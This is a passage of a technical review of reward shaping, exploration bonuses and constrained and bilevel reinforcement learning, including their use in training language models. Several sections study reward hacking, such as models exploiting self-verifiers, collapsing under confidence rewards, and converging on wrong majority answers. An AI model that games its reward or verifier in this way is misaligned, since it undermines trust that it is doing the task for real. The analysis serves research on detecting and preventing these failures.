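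Liu and Zhu also say that the constraint alone beat RICE, a method that resumes training from the states with the most influence on the agent's return. In their results, however, RICE had the higher return on all four robots with delayed rewards, though two of the differences are tiny. The tables report returns but not costs, so they don't show how well the agents kept to the budget. The missing costs would matter a great deal if they marked injuries, but they matter little here because they mark suspected mistakes and the goal is a high return.

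### Which conditions are typical and which are hard to check

Most theory for constrained bilevel problems comes from outside reinforcement learning and assumes a convex inner problem. The method of Nie and colleagues illustrates what convexity makes possible. They replace the requirement that the inner solution be optimal with a requirement that its score be close to the best achievable, and handle the inner constraints with an augmented Lagrangian, which combines a multiplier with a penalty on violations. For a constraint $H \le 0$, a multiplier $z$ and a parameter $\rho$, the added term is

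$$\frac{1}{2\rho}\big[\max(0,\ \rho z + H)\big]^2$$

In the A-or-B example at $c = 0.2$, an exact agent gains 1.1 for each unit of probability it moves to room B. With $\rho = 0.1$ and no multiplier, the agent enters room B 61% of the time, above the 50% limit. With the multiplier $z = 1.1$, it enters exactly 50% of the time. A penalty alone would need an extremely small $\rho$ to come this close.

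A further term keeps the multiplier near a reference value, which gives the inner calculation a single, stable solution. The method then needs about $\epsilon^{-2}$ samples at each level, times factors that grow with the penalty weights. This is far fewer than $\epsilon^{-8}$, but the two rates apply to different problems. A constrained Markov decision process is convex in a policy's visit counts, because both return and cost are linear in them, but not in the parameters of the policy network the agent trains.

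The reinforcement learning methods need other conditions instead:

| Condition | What it provides | How a designer could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Some policy stays strictly within the limit | A finite multiplier | Run a known safe policy and measure its cost |
| The same margin holds for every setting of an adjustable constraint | One cap on the multiplier throughout training | Bound how far the settings can change the cost |
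| Rewards are bounded and smooth in their parameters | A usable outer gradient | Build it into the reward network |
| Every change to the policy's parameters changes its behaviour by some minimum amount | A stable natural gradient | Very hard for a neural network; false for a softmax table |
| The policy network can express the advantages of different actions | A small final error | Requires the states that an unknown optimal policy visits |

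When the safety limit is fixed and only the reward changes, the second condition reduces to the first. The margin still affects training. In *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses*, the cap on the multiplier must be at least $4R/\big((1-\gamma)\,\text{margin}\big)$, where $R$ bounds the reward. With $R = 1$, a discount of 0.99 and a margin of 0.1, the cap is 4,000.

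Analyses of policy gradients often assume the last two conditions, but that doesn't make them likely to hold. The paper gives an example of a policy class that satisfies all its assumptions, but the policies in it ignore the state. At a discount of 0.9, the paper's error term for this class is at least $200R$, while no two policies can differ in return by more than $20R$. The example therefore shows that the assumptions are consistent, but the resulting guarantee gives no information about how good the policy is. The analysis also requires some randomness in every transition, which excludes deterministic games. Like the sampled-data method of Yang and colleagues, it needs a simulator that can be reset, in this case to a state the agent has visited.

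### Task return and constraint violation are separate errors

A method can meet its limit and still lose task return, or the reverse, so the two errors need separate guarantees.

| Method | Task return or outer score | Violation during training | Violation at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate responses | Reaches a near-stationary point | Average over a run falls as $1/\sqrt{K}$, down to a floor | Same bound, on average over returned policies |
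| UTILITY | Best possible in the limit, if the theorem's conditions hold | No bound | Cost approaches the budget as the middle loop runs longer |
| Augmented Lagrangian | Reaches a near-stationary point | Penalised but allowed | Within a chosen tolerance, with an optional last step to restore feasibility |

The approximate-response method also bounds how far the inner policy's mixed return can fall below the best permitted mixed return. But a policy with a small gap in mixed return can still lose much of the task return, as in the near-tie at $c = 0.091$ for penalty methods.

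The algorithm's bound on violations is an average, so policies under the limit offset policies over it. If the inner agent alternates between A and B, as in the earlier multiplier example, the expected violation is zero, but half the time the algorithm returns a policy whose constraint cost is twice the limit.

Violations early in training are also likely to recur, because every outer update starts a new inner run from the same initial policy with the multiplier at zero. The agent begins each run by ignoring the cost and has to learn the limit again. This only wastes computation in a simulator, but on real equipment the agent would repeat the phase when it is most likely to violate the limit every time the reward changed.

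## Applying these methods to language model training

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers often improve these models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, for example by comparing a final number with an answer key or running code against test cases. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and an episode is one complete answer. The check supplies the task reward only at the end, so an answer of 5,000 tokens receives a single reward.

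Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO that needs no value network. For each problem the model writes a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and the advantage of each answer is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If every answer in a group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. This is common when problems are hard. In *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026) trained a model with about a billion parameters on 200 short programming tasks, with four answers per group. They found that 74% of the groups gave no training signal.

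To get more training signal, researchers use quantities the model can compute itself, such as how surprising its answer was or how confident it was in that answer. If they add such a quantity to the correctness check, the check still defines the task reward, but replacing the check leaves training with no task reward. The model then improves only while its confidence correlates with correctness.

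### A curiosity bonus with a cap

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, rewarded a model for answers that it found surprising. For an answer $o$ of $T$ tokens to a question $q$, the bonus is the average surprise per token:

$$B(q,o) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$$

Without a limit this would reward gibberish, which is always surprising. The agent therefore receives

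$$\tilde r = r + \omega\,\min\!\Big(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\ \alpha B\Big)$$

where $r$ is +1 for a correct answer and -1 for a wrong one, $\kappa$ sets the cap, $\alpha$ scales the surprise and $\omega$ is a weight that can change during training.

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong answer earns -1, and the surprise bonus is at most half the size of the reward. Correct answers then score at least 1 and wrong ones at most -0.5, so a wrong answer can't outscore a correct one, however surprising it is. More generally, if the bonus lies between 0 and $b$, every correct answer outscores every wrong one for any $b$ below 2, and wrong answers keep a negative score for any $b$ below 1. Dai and colleagues used a stricter cap in their experiments, a third of the reward times the weight $\omega$.

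The choice of +1 and -1 matters because if wrong answers scored 0, the cap on their bonus would also be 0, and the model would get no bonus for exploring until it found a correct answer.

### What the cap leaves unprotected

A reward that ranks individual answers correctly can still rank a less accurate policy above a more accurate one. A policy with accuracy $a$ has an average task reward of $2a-1$, and the bonus adds between 0 and $b$. If $b = 1/3$, a policy that is right 50% of the time and never surprising scores 0, while one that is right 45% of the time and earns the full bonus scores 0.23. Because one network answers every question, a change that earns more bonus on some questions can reduce accuracy on others.

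The cap limits this loss. If $a^*$ is the best accuracy any policy can reach, a policy that reaches it scores at least $2a^*-1$, and a policy with accuracy $a$ scores at most $2a-1+b$. The policy with the highest mixed score therefore has an accuracy of at least $a^*-b/2$, so the loss is at most 17 percentage points with a cap of a third and 25 with a cap of a half. In the terms used earlier, the cap bounds the loss but does not guarantee policy invariance, and the loss goes to zero only if the weight does.

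The bonus also affects how correct answers rank against each other. With a cap of a third, a correct answer written in an unusual way can score 1.33, while a predictable one scores 1. The unusual answer is sometimes a useful new method and sometimes a lucky guess after confused reasoning, and both the correctness check and the bonus can reward the two equally.

GRPO's normalisation causes a subtler problem because it removes the size of the bonus, which is what the cap controls. If a group has four wrong answers with bonuses of 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.13, their advantages are -1.34, -0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 instead of zero, and they would be the same if every bonus were ten times smaller. The most surprising wrong answer is reinforced more strongly than a correct answer in a group with two right and two wrong, where the correct answer's advantage is 1.

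This can happen even when the group contains a correct answer. Suppose one answer out of eight is correct and earns no bonus, six are wrong and earn no bonus, and one is wrong but earns the full bonus of one third. The group's mean score is -0.71 and the wrong answer with the bonus scores -0.67, so its advantage is positive. Training therefore makes it more likely, even though the cap keeps its score negative and below the correct answer's.

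This may be acceptable when the whole group is wrong, because the check then cannot distinguish between the answers and trying unusual ones is reasonable. But it means the cap does not limit how strongly the bonus affects training. Dai and colleagues prove that the bonus raises surprising correct answers more than predictable ones, and lowers confident wrong answers more than surprising ones. Their proof covers a single idealised update on the unnormalised scores, and it does not compare correct answers with wrong ones.

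### Results with the capped bonus

Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, for 300 steps on about 17,000 maths problems. They then tested it on MATH and on problems from two American competitions, AMC and the harder AIME. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for GRPO with different schedules for the weight $\omega$.

| Schedule for the bonus | MATH | AMC 2023 | AIME, mean of 2024 and 2025 | Average of the four tests |
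|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 87.3 | 63.6 | 20.9 | 48.2 |
| Constant weight | 85.1 | 64.5 | 21.6 | 48.2 |
| Linear fade | 85.4 | 66.1 | 21.7 | 48.7 |
| Cosine fade | 86.7 | 68.1 | 22.0 | 49.7 |
| High at first, then switched off | 87.7 | 67.8 | 23.4 | 50.6 |

The capped bonus did not improve the average when its weight was constant. The benefit came from exploring early and then removing the bonus, as in PIES. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, fading out the bonus in a similar way ruined the agent's performance, because the agent needed the bonus to keep finding any reward. The language model did not need a bonus to find reward, since GRPO without one already raised its average from 9.2 to 48.2.

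The gains are small for tests of this size. AIME has 30 problems a year, so a gain of 2.5 points is less than one problem. Dai and colleagues report one score per setting and no spread between training runs, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference between two fades is noise.

Another bonus was tested with PPO, which has a value network. The network has several output heads, trained on different samples of the data, and disagreement between them is treated as a sign of unfamiliar text. The bonus is added after each token's advantage is computed and is capped at a third of its size, so it can't turn a negative advantage positive. PPO averaged 46.5 without the bonus, 46.6 with two heads and 48.6 with sixteen.

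The surprise bonus also kept the model more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. In ordinary GRPO training, the model showed this gap early on, but it closed as training continued. Keeping the gap may be as useful as the extra points, because it would help someone who later wants to use the model's confidence to choose among its answers.

### Counting how often the model has reasoned this way

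Dai and colleagues first tried an ordinary count bonus. They turned each answer into a vector, hashed the vectors into cells and counted visits to each cell, but most answers landed in the same few cells, so the counts hardly distinguished one answer from another.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Count Counts*, found a way around this with a method they call MERCI. Each time the model reaches a piece of text $s$, the program draws 20 random numbers, each +1 or -1, and trains a second network $f$ to predict them from the text. Nobody can predict coin flips, so the best the network can do is to output the average of the flips it has seen for that text. After one visit the average of a coin is +1 or -1, and its square is 1. After four visits the square is 1/4 on average, and after $n$ visits it is $1/n$. With $d$ coins,

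$$\frac{1}{d}\lVert f(s)\rVert^2 \approx \frac{1}{n(s)}$$

The network gives similar outputs for similar texts, so a passage can still count as familiar even if the model has never written it word for word. This requires a second copy of the language model, which processes every answer to provide the input to the coin-flip predictor.

The method then restricts the bonus to a budget. In the maths runs it keeps only the 30% of tokens with the highest novelty in each answer, and among those only unbroken runs of several tokens. A last filter removes text that has nothing to do with the problem, such as repetition, rare characters, and Python code in a task where the model can't run code. The program combines what is left into one bonus per answer, compares it with the rest of the group and discards it if it is below average. If $E$ is the resulting score, the new advantage is

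$$A_{\text{new}} = A + \min\!\big(\gamma E,\ \tfrac12 |A|\big)$$

Here the cap comes after normalisation, which removes the problem with the surprising wrong answer. In a group with one correct answer out of eight, the wrong answers have an advantage of -0.38, and novelty can raise that to at most -0.19. But in a group where every answer is wrong, $A$ is zero and so is the cap. The bonus is therefore zero in exactly the groups that give GRPO no signal, which made up 74% of groups in Singh and colleagues' programming test. It can change how the model learns from problems it sometimes solves, but it can't directly help with problems it never solves.

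MERCI nevertheless improved the results. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved the maths problems, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the database queries, whose results are in the last three columns. The query model had trained on Bird but not on Spider. DAPO is a later variant of GRPO.

| Training | Maths, average of six tests | Bird, one attempt | Spider, one attempt | Spider, any of 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
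| None | – | 42.4 | 69.0 | 94.6 |
| GRPO | 40.5 | 60.7 | 74.7 | 82.9 |
| GRPO with MERCI | 42.2 | 63.0 | 78.0 | 85.6 |
| DAPO | 42.2 | 63.2 | 76.8 | 87.2 |
| DAPO with MERCI | 44.9 | 64.1 | 77.3 | 88.5 |

The last column is a reason for caution about the word "exploration", because training reduced the share of problems the model solved within 16 attempts. Before any reinforcement learning, the model solved 94.6% of the Spider problems at least once. GRPO made single attempts more reliable but cut that figure to 82.9%, and the bonus recovered less than a quarter of the loss.

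Without the filter for irrelevant text, the maths average fell to 38.9, below the 40.5 of GRPO with no bonus. This is the noisy-television problem again, since the model can always produce novel text that doesn't help. The cap was still in place, so keeping the bonus small was not enough. The filter worked, but it relies on a person's list of the kinds of novelty that don't count, and a designer would have to write a new list for each kind of task.

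### Teaching a critic to write useful feedback

Another way to give more information than a single number is to describe in words what is wrong with an answer. In the method of Singh and colleagues, called Bi-NAC, a model called the actor writes a first answer $y_0$ to a problem $x$. A critic, which is also a language model, reads the answer and writes feedback $z$. The actor then writes a second answer $y_1$, and a program checks only that one. If $\phi$ stands for the critic's parameters and $\theta$ for the actor's, the problem is

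$$\max_\phi\ J\big(\phi,\theta^*(\phi)\big) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(\phi) = \arg\max_\theta J(\phi,\theta), \qquad J = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y_1)\big]$$

and $R$ is 1 if the second answer passes the check and 0 otherwise.

This is a bilevel problem like the earlier ones, but the feedback is an input to the actor rather than an auxiliary reward. The actor is not rewarded for following the feedback, so it has no second reward to pursue instead of the task reward. Bad feedback can still slow the actor down or lead it to abandon a correct answer.

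Both levels also maximise the same quantity, so choosing the best critic for an actor that responds perfectly gives the same result as choosing the best actor and critic together. Using two levels doesn't change the ideal solution, just as HEPO's constraint doesn't change the ideal policy, so any benefit must come from how the levels affect training. In practice, Singh and colleagues penalise the actor's distance from its best response, which avoids second derivatives, as the Hessian-free methods do.

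On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, the untrained actor got 26.2% right. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised this to 36.6%, and adding feedback from an untrained critic gave 39.6%. Training both the actor and the critic gave 46.6%. Part of the gain from 39.6% to 46.6% may come from the actor learning to use feedback rather than from better feedback.

Singh and colleagues emphasise that Bi-NAC with 2 billion parameters beat GRPO with 3 billion on this test, 46.6% to 41.4%. But Bi-NAC writes two answers and a critique for each problem, while GRPO writes only one answer, so parameter counts alone don't show how much work each method does. SCoRe, which trains a model to correct its own first attempt, is a closer match. With 3-billion-parameter models, SCoRe reached 45.2% on the maths problems and Bi-NAC 51.4%.

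The critic's reward depends only on whether the actor's second answer is right, so the objective doesn't penalize the critic for solving the problem itself and telling the actor the answer. This would be harmless if the two models were used together, but it would be a failure if the goal were to remove the critic after training and keep a better actor.

### Replacing the check with votes or confidence

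All of these methods need a reliable check. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, studied what happens without one. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the same 17,000 maths problems as Dai and colleagues, but withheld the answers and tested five rewards computed from the model's own output. Four measure the model's confidence, and one counts votes among its answers. They tuned each reward separately.

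| Reward | What earns it | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Giving the most common final answer in the group | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from uniform | Slow decline |
| Probability | A high probability for the whole answer | Very short answers |
| Token-level entropy | Little uncertainty about each next token | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | High average log-probability of the tokens written | Repetitive text |

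The last three failures follow from the formulas. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every extra token lowers it. At a probability of 0.9 per token, an answer of 10 tokens scores 0.35 and one of 50 tokens scores 0.005, so the model learns to stop early. The two entropy rewards are averages, which don't penalise length, but repeating a phrase raises the average because the repeated text is very easy to predict.

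The vote does not have this quirk. At first, accuracy on the three competition tests matched or exceeded that of a model trained on the answer key, but later it fell while the vote reward kept rising.

He and colleagues explain this with a short calculation. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives the current majority answer. If each round of training finds the best policy for the vote reward minus $\beta$ times the distance from the previous policy, the new probability is

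$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 1$, a majority of 40% becomes 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real updates are smaller than this ideal, but as long as the majority answer stays the same and each update favours it, its probability approaches 1. The update doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so training makes a model more reliable if its most common answer is usually right, but teaches it to give the wrong answer every time if that is its most common one.

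Tests on single problems support this. He et al. trained the model on each of 25 problems separately, using trajectory-level entropy as the reward. In 22 cases, training only raised the probability of the answer that was already most likely, whether it was right or wrong. In the other three, the model's answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

### Did a KL penalty help?

A common safeguard in language model training is the KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving its token probabilities away from those of the starting model. He et al. added one with a weight of 0.005. It delayed the collapse of the vote reward by about 40 steps but made training noisier. It made little difference for the other rewards.

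They suggest that the penalty and the reward pull in opposite directions and make training oscillate. The penalty's low weight may be a simpler explanation. If the final answer is treated as a single choice and the majority answer starts at 40%, moving it to 100% adds a penalty of $0.005 \times \log(1/0.4)$, or about 0.005, and raises the vote reward by 0.6. A penalty that small could not prevent the move, so the experiments show that this weight was too low. A much higher weight remains untested. It would keep the model close to where it started, which also limits what it can gain.

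Other settings changed the timing of collapse much more. Updating the model after every problem, instead of after a batch of 64, caused collapse within 20 steps. Training with groups of 32 answers collapsed within 180 steps, while training with groups of eight lasted for a full pass through the data. With the most stable combination of settings He and colleagues found, training collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes.

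### Small sets of problems

Whether the vote reward collapsed also depended on the amount of data. It collapsed within 600 steps with 512 or more problems, but not with 32 or 128. He and colleagues think a model can memorise answers to a few problems without changing how it reasons, whereas thousands of problems shift its overall behaviour in one direction. After 600 steps, the model trained on 32 problems had moved about half as far from its starting point as the one trained on 512.

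Rewarding answers that match the majority vote is useful for adapting a model to a small set of problems when no answers are available. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 raised its accuracy on single attempts to 68.1%. Before training, even a vote among 1,024 of its answers was right only 50.8% of the time. The 1.5-billion-parameter version reached 48.9%, compared with 37.3% for its vote. The models were tested on the same problems they were trained on, so these figures measure adaptation to that set, not general skill.

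### Confidence rewards for writing code

Voting is hard to apply to programs because two programs can do the same thing with different text. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore tested four confidence rewards: self-certainty, the two kinds of entropy, and probability disparity, which is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely next tokens. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 6,753 programming problems. Their baseline, GRPO with real test cases, stayed stable and reached 15.4% accuracy on the LiveCodeBench v5 benchmark. The table gives accuracy on the same benchmark.

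| Reward | Peak | End of run, no KL penalty | End of run, KL penalty of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 15.2% | 9.3% | 13.0% |
| Token-level entropy | 16.6% | 13.9% | 12.7% |
| Trajectory-level entropy | 15.1% | 13.9% | 14.2% |
| Probability disparity | 15.0% | 13.3% | 14.1% |

All four rewards worked about as well as real tests for the first 30 to 50 steps, but performance then declined. By step 100, the average answer had shrunk from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, while answers under GRPO stayed at around 5,300. In longer runs, the models trained on the two entropy rewards and on disparity instead ended up padding their answers almost to the limit of 8,192 tokens.

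Results were better with the KL penalty for three rewards and worse for one. The large improvement for self-certainty is not a fair comparison, because the run without the penalty lasted 200 steps and the run with it only 80. The other three differences were about a point. On a 7-billion-parameter code model, the penalty slowed the loss of variety but did not improve final accuracy by much.

Jin and colleagues also trained two of the models on random rewards. In a version of the 1.5-billion-parameter experiment that allowed longer answers, the model scored 15.2% on LiveCodeBench v5 with random rewards, 14.5% with the best confidence reward, and 18.5% with rewards from real tests. Confidence therefore gave this model no measurable information about which programs work. Training on confidence also made the model more confident in both correct and incorrect programs, so the signal became less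 informative as training went on.

Unlike the other models, Qwen3-4B scored higher on LiveCodeBench v5 when trained with self-certainty (41.5%) than with real tests (34.6%), and the lead lasted to the end of the run. On the newer v6, the two rewards were about level, at 26.3% and 26.5%. Jin and colleagues suggest that a model with enough capacity can learn from confidence without collapsing. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the 7-billion-parameter model scored higher with real tests (22.1%) than with self-certainty (17.1%). He and colleagues also found that the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model collapsed sooner under voting than the 1.7-billion-parameter one. How well a model's confidence matches its accuracy before training seems to matter more than size.

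Training a model on its own confidence before GRPO saved some test cases but didn't improve the result. Starting GRPO after 50 steps of training on self-certainty gave 15.1%, about the same as starting from scratch. Starting after 105 steps gave 12.0%, because the longer warm-up did damage that 40 steps of GRPO could not undo.

### Limits on several reward models at once

Developers have no program that checks an answer for qualities such as politeness or clarity, so they train a reward model, a network that predicts how people would rate the answer. They often combine several reward models, each for a different quality. Each model only approximates human judgement, and past some point, answers with higher scores get worse ratings from people.

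*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz et al., 2023) addresses this by estimating the point at which each score stops being a useful guide and using Lagrange multipliers to keep the model from going past it. The method sets a ceiling on rewards that the designer trusts only up to a point, whereas EIPO and HEPO set a floor under a reward that the designer trusts. Suppose a clarity score is a good guide up to 0.7. While the score is at 0.5, its multiplier gives it weight in training. As the score approaches 0.7, the weight falls, and the model can no longer gain by writing ever simpler sentences. Unlike EIPO and HEPO, this method also doesn't need to train a second policy, which takes a lot of compute when the policy is a language model.

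The ceilings are hard to find. Moskovitz and colleagues showed that they depend on how the reward models correlate, so a ceiling measured for one reward model alone may be wrong when training uses several. Finding them also requires a better measure of quality, at least for a while. The 2026 results on voting suggest that a ceiling may not carry over to new data either. With 32 problems, the vote reward rose to nearly 1 and accuracy did not fall, but with larger sets, accuracy fell as the vote reward rose. A ceiling strict enough for the larger sets would have stopped training on the small one unnecessarily.

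### When the check itself rewards wrong answers

A model can sometimes raise the task reward without doing the task, like the warehouse robot that keeps reshelving one parcel. In that case, methods that keep auxiliary rewards aligned with the task reward preserve the wrong objective.

One of He and colleagues' experiments is an unusually clean case. They picked 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was almost always wrong, and trained on the vote. After about 100 steps the majority answer was wrong on every one of the 32 problems, while the vote reward was approaching its maximum. (Accuracy on separate competition problems still improved, which fits their view that small sets do little general harm.)

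A designer could treat that vote as the task reward and apply the methods from earlier sections. If five of eight answers give 12, which is wrong, and three give 15, which is right, the vote return is 5/8, or 0.625.

- A constraint that requires the agent to match a reference policy is satisfied when all eight answers are 12, because the vote return is then 1. The Lagrange multiplier has no violation to respond to.
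- ADOPS compares each action with the current policy's value. Answering 15 earns 0, which is below 0.625, so it counts as worse for the task. If an exploration bonus made 15 look attractive, ADOPS would take the excess away.
- A bilevel method scores a learned reward, or a critic's feedback, by the vote return it leads to. It would keep whatever makes the model agree with itself fastest.

A policy-invariant bonus would also preserve the policy that answers 12 every time. A bonus without that guarantee could do better by accident if it kept the model trying 15 long enough to change the majority answer.

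A model that checks its own work can also be exploited, though the outcome was better in the one case He and colleagues tested. The task, which is hard to do but easy to verify, was to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The same model wrote the expressions and then judged them. Around step 200 its verdicts became less accurate because the policy began to exploit the verifier, but they recovered, and true performance rose throughout. An instruction-tuned version of the model went from just above 60% to over 80%. The base model succeeded with only one of two verification prompts, a stricter one that told it to reject anything that isn't a valid expression and not to look for a solution itself. It succeeded because the check improved, and constraining the policy would not have had the same effect.

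He and colleagues conclude that checks outside the model, such as running a program or verifying a formal proof, are the more promising basis for training at scale, because they don't get weaker as the model changes. A compiler does apply the same rules however the model changes, but a set of test cases covers only the inputs someone thought to include, so a program can pass them all and still be wrong. Jin and colleagues used training problems with extensive extra test cases to reduce the number of wrong programs that earn a reward.

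## Checking whether the task reward still governs the agent

An agent trained with a bonus may end up with a low task return because the bonus drew it away from the task, or because it never learned the task. The first problem calls for a smaller bonus, while the second may call for a larger one. To tell them apart, a designer can compare the trained agent with any policy that has a higher task return by scoring both on the mixed reward. If the trained agent has the higher mixed return, the two rewards rank the policies differently, and better training would not help. If its mixed return is also lower, training has missed a policy that scores higher on both rewards, which suggests slow learning or weak exploration.

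Suppose an agent has settled in room B. At $c = 0.2$ its mixed return is 2, compared with 0.9 for path A, so the bonus is causing the problem. At $c = 0.05$ its mixed return is only 0.5, which is lower than path A's, so the agent has failed to learn the better policy. This comparison requires scoring both policies with the same frozen copy of the bonus, because a novelty bonus shrinks during training, so totals logged at different times aren't comparable.

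### Before training

In potential-based shaping, the discounted shaping rewards over any complete episode should add up to minus the potential of the starting state. For PBIM and GRM, the added rewards should total zero. A program can test these totals before the agent learns anything, and a few hundred episodes of random play are enough to find most violations.

One common cause is a nonzero potential at the end of an episode. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) stresses that the potential must also be zero when a time limit cuts the episode short. Another cause is a mismatch between the discount in the shaping formula and the one the agent uses. If room B has a potential of 2 and the formula uses 0.95 while the agent uses 0.9, the agent receives a shaping reward of 1.9 for entering the room and −0.1 for each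 later step there. The discounted total is $1.9 - 0.1 \times 9 = 1$ instead of 0, so the agent prefers room B to path A.

For a bonus that doesn't cancel, the designer can calculate the most task return the agent could lose. A bonus between 0 and $c$ per step adds at most $c/(1-\gamma)$ to any policy's return, so the best policy for the mixed reward earns at most that much less task return than the best policy for the task alone. At a discount of 0.99, a bonus of up to 0.01 per step could reduce task return by as much as 1.

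The designer should also list everything the auxiliary reward depends on and compare the list with the theorem's assumptions. Bahrpeyma points out that if a potential depends on the agent's own value estimates or stored experience, the invariance result applies to a larger process that includes the learner. That result doesn't guarantee that the original task keeps its optimal policies.

### Old transitions with a new potential

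Many algorithms store past transitions in a replay buffer and later train on random samples of them. If the potential has changed since a transition was stored, the program can keep the recorded shaping reward or recompute it. If it recomputes only one of the two potentials in the formula, the potentials no longer cancel across successive steps.

Suppose room B's potential was 2 when the agent recorded its transitions and is now 2.2. The table shows what the agent learns to expect from entering and staying, with a discount factor of 0.9.

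| Potentials used | Reward for entering | Reward for each later step | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old for both terms | 1.80 | -0.20 | 0 |
| New for both terms | 1.98 | -0.22 | 0 |
| New for arrival, old for departure | 1.98 | -0.02 | 1.80 |

In the last row, every step gives $0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$ too much reward, which adds up to $0.18/(1-0.9) = 1.8$ over an endless stay. Room B is now worth twice as much as path A. Any rise in the potential of more than 0.1 would reverse the agent's choice. A fall of 0.2 would instead create a penalty of 1.8, which could keep the agent out of a room the task requires it to enter.

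Storing both original potentials with each transition avoids this mismatch, but a random sample from the buffer still mixes transitions from different times. If the buffer's examples of entering room B are old and its examples of staying there are new, the total is $1.80 - 0.22 \times 9 = -0.18$. Recomputing both terms with the current potential removes that error, but the agent faces a slightly different learning problem every time the potential changes. Bahrpeyma suggests either changing the potential only at set intervals and emptying the buffer each time, which wastes data, or limiting how fast the potential can change. He found no controlled study of which choice works best.

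This problem can be hard to detect from a paper. Bahrpeyma discusses a 2026 method, also by Müller and Kudenko, that learns a potential from a vision-language model's preferences and periodically recomputes the stored rewards. The published description doesn't make clear whether both terms are recomputed, so he treats the claim of policy invariance as unverified. Algorithms that add up rewards over several steps require the same care, because every transition in the sum needs a matching pair of potentials.

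### Normalisation and critics that lag behind

Training programs often divide rewards by a running estimate of their spread. Dividing every reward by the same fixed number is harmless, but a changing divisor stops the shaping rewards from cancelling. Suppose room B has a potential of 2 and the divisor rises from 1 to 2 after the first step. Entering the room still gives a reward of 1.8, but each later step subtracts only 0.1, for a total of 0.9. Path A's reward arrives on the second step and is halved, so path A is worth 0.45, less than room B.

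Subtracting a running average can also change the best policy. If the average reward is -0.15, subtracting it adds 0.15 to every step. Path A ends after two steps, so it is then worth about 1.19, while room B is worth 1.5 even with no bonus. As Müller and Kudenko point out, adding the same constant to every reward can change the optimal policy when episodes can end.

Normalising the task reward and the bonus separately keeps one from dominating the other, but it can also stop the bonus from fading. If the bonus and its spread both shrink tenfold, dividing the bonus by its spread gives the same value as before. The designer should log both divisors and the size of each reward after normalisation.

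Bootstrapping, which trains a critic toward a target that includes its own estimate of the next state's value, causes a further problem. Suppose every potential is correctly paired and room B's potential rises from 2 to 3.2. Entering the room now gives a reward of 2.88, but the critic's estimate for being there is still -2, which was correct for the old potential. The estimated value of entering is therefore $2.88 - 0.9 \times 2 = 1.08$, more than that of path A, until the critic's estimate falls to -3.2.

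The designer can distinguish this lag from a pairing error by freezing the potential and continuing to train the critic on correctly recomputed rewards. A false preference caused by lag should then disappear. If the potential comes from the critic, every update to the critic also changes the target it is trained on. According to Bahrpeyma, existing analysis of this feedback mostly covers small tables of values and doesn't extend to neural networks with replay.

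### Adding a constant to the potential

Adding the same number to every potential seems harmless, because shaping depends on differences. But the potential has to stay at zero at the end of an episode, so the designer can only shift the other states. Müller and Kudenko write the shifted potential as

$$\Phi_b(s) = \Phi(s) + \frac{b}{\gamma - 1}$$

This shift adds $b$ to the reward on every step before the last and $b/(1-\gamma)$ on the last one. At a discount of 0.99, a shift of $b = 1$ adds 1 per step and 100 at the end. The discounted total of the added reward is 100 however long the episode lasts, so the best policy doesn't change. But an agent that is still learning may learn that ending an episode earns 100 long before it learns about the other rewards.

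In Müller and Kudenko's Cart Pole experiment, a deep learning agent earned 1 for each step it kept a pole upright. The agent learned faster with shaping than without it when $b$ was zero or below, but its episodes stayed close to zero length when $b$ was above zero. In Mountain Car, which gives a reward of -1 per step, only $b = 0$ and $b = 1$ reliably led to a solution, and $b = 1$ worked best. They ran each setting ten times.

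Their rule for choosing the shift is $b = (1-\gamma)Q_{\text{init}} - r$, where $Q_{\text{init}}$ is the starting Q-value and $r$ is the usual reward per step. The rule makes steps toward a higher potential look better than the starting Q-value, and other steps look worse. It matches the Mountain Car result but can cause problems when episodes end early. In a grid world with a reward of -1 per step and a discount of 0.95, this shift added about 20 to the reward at the end of every episode, including those cut off at 250 steps. Some runs got stuck returning to a square where a time limit had once ended an episode.

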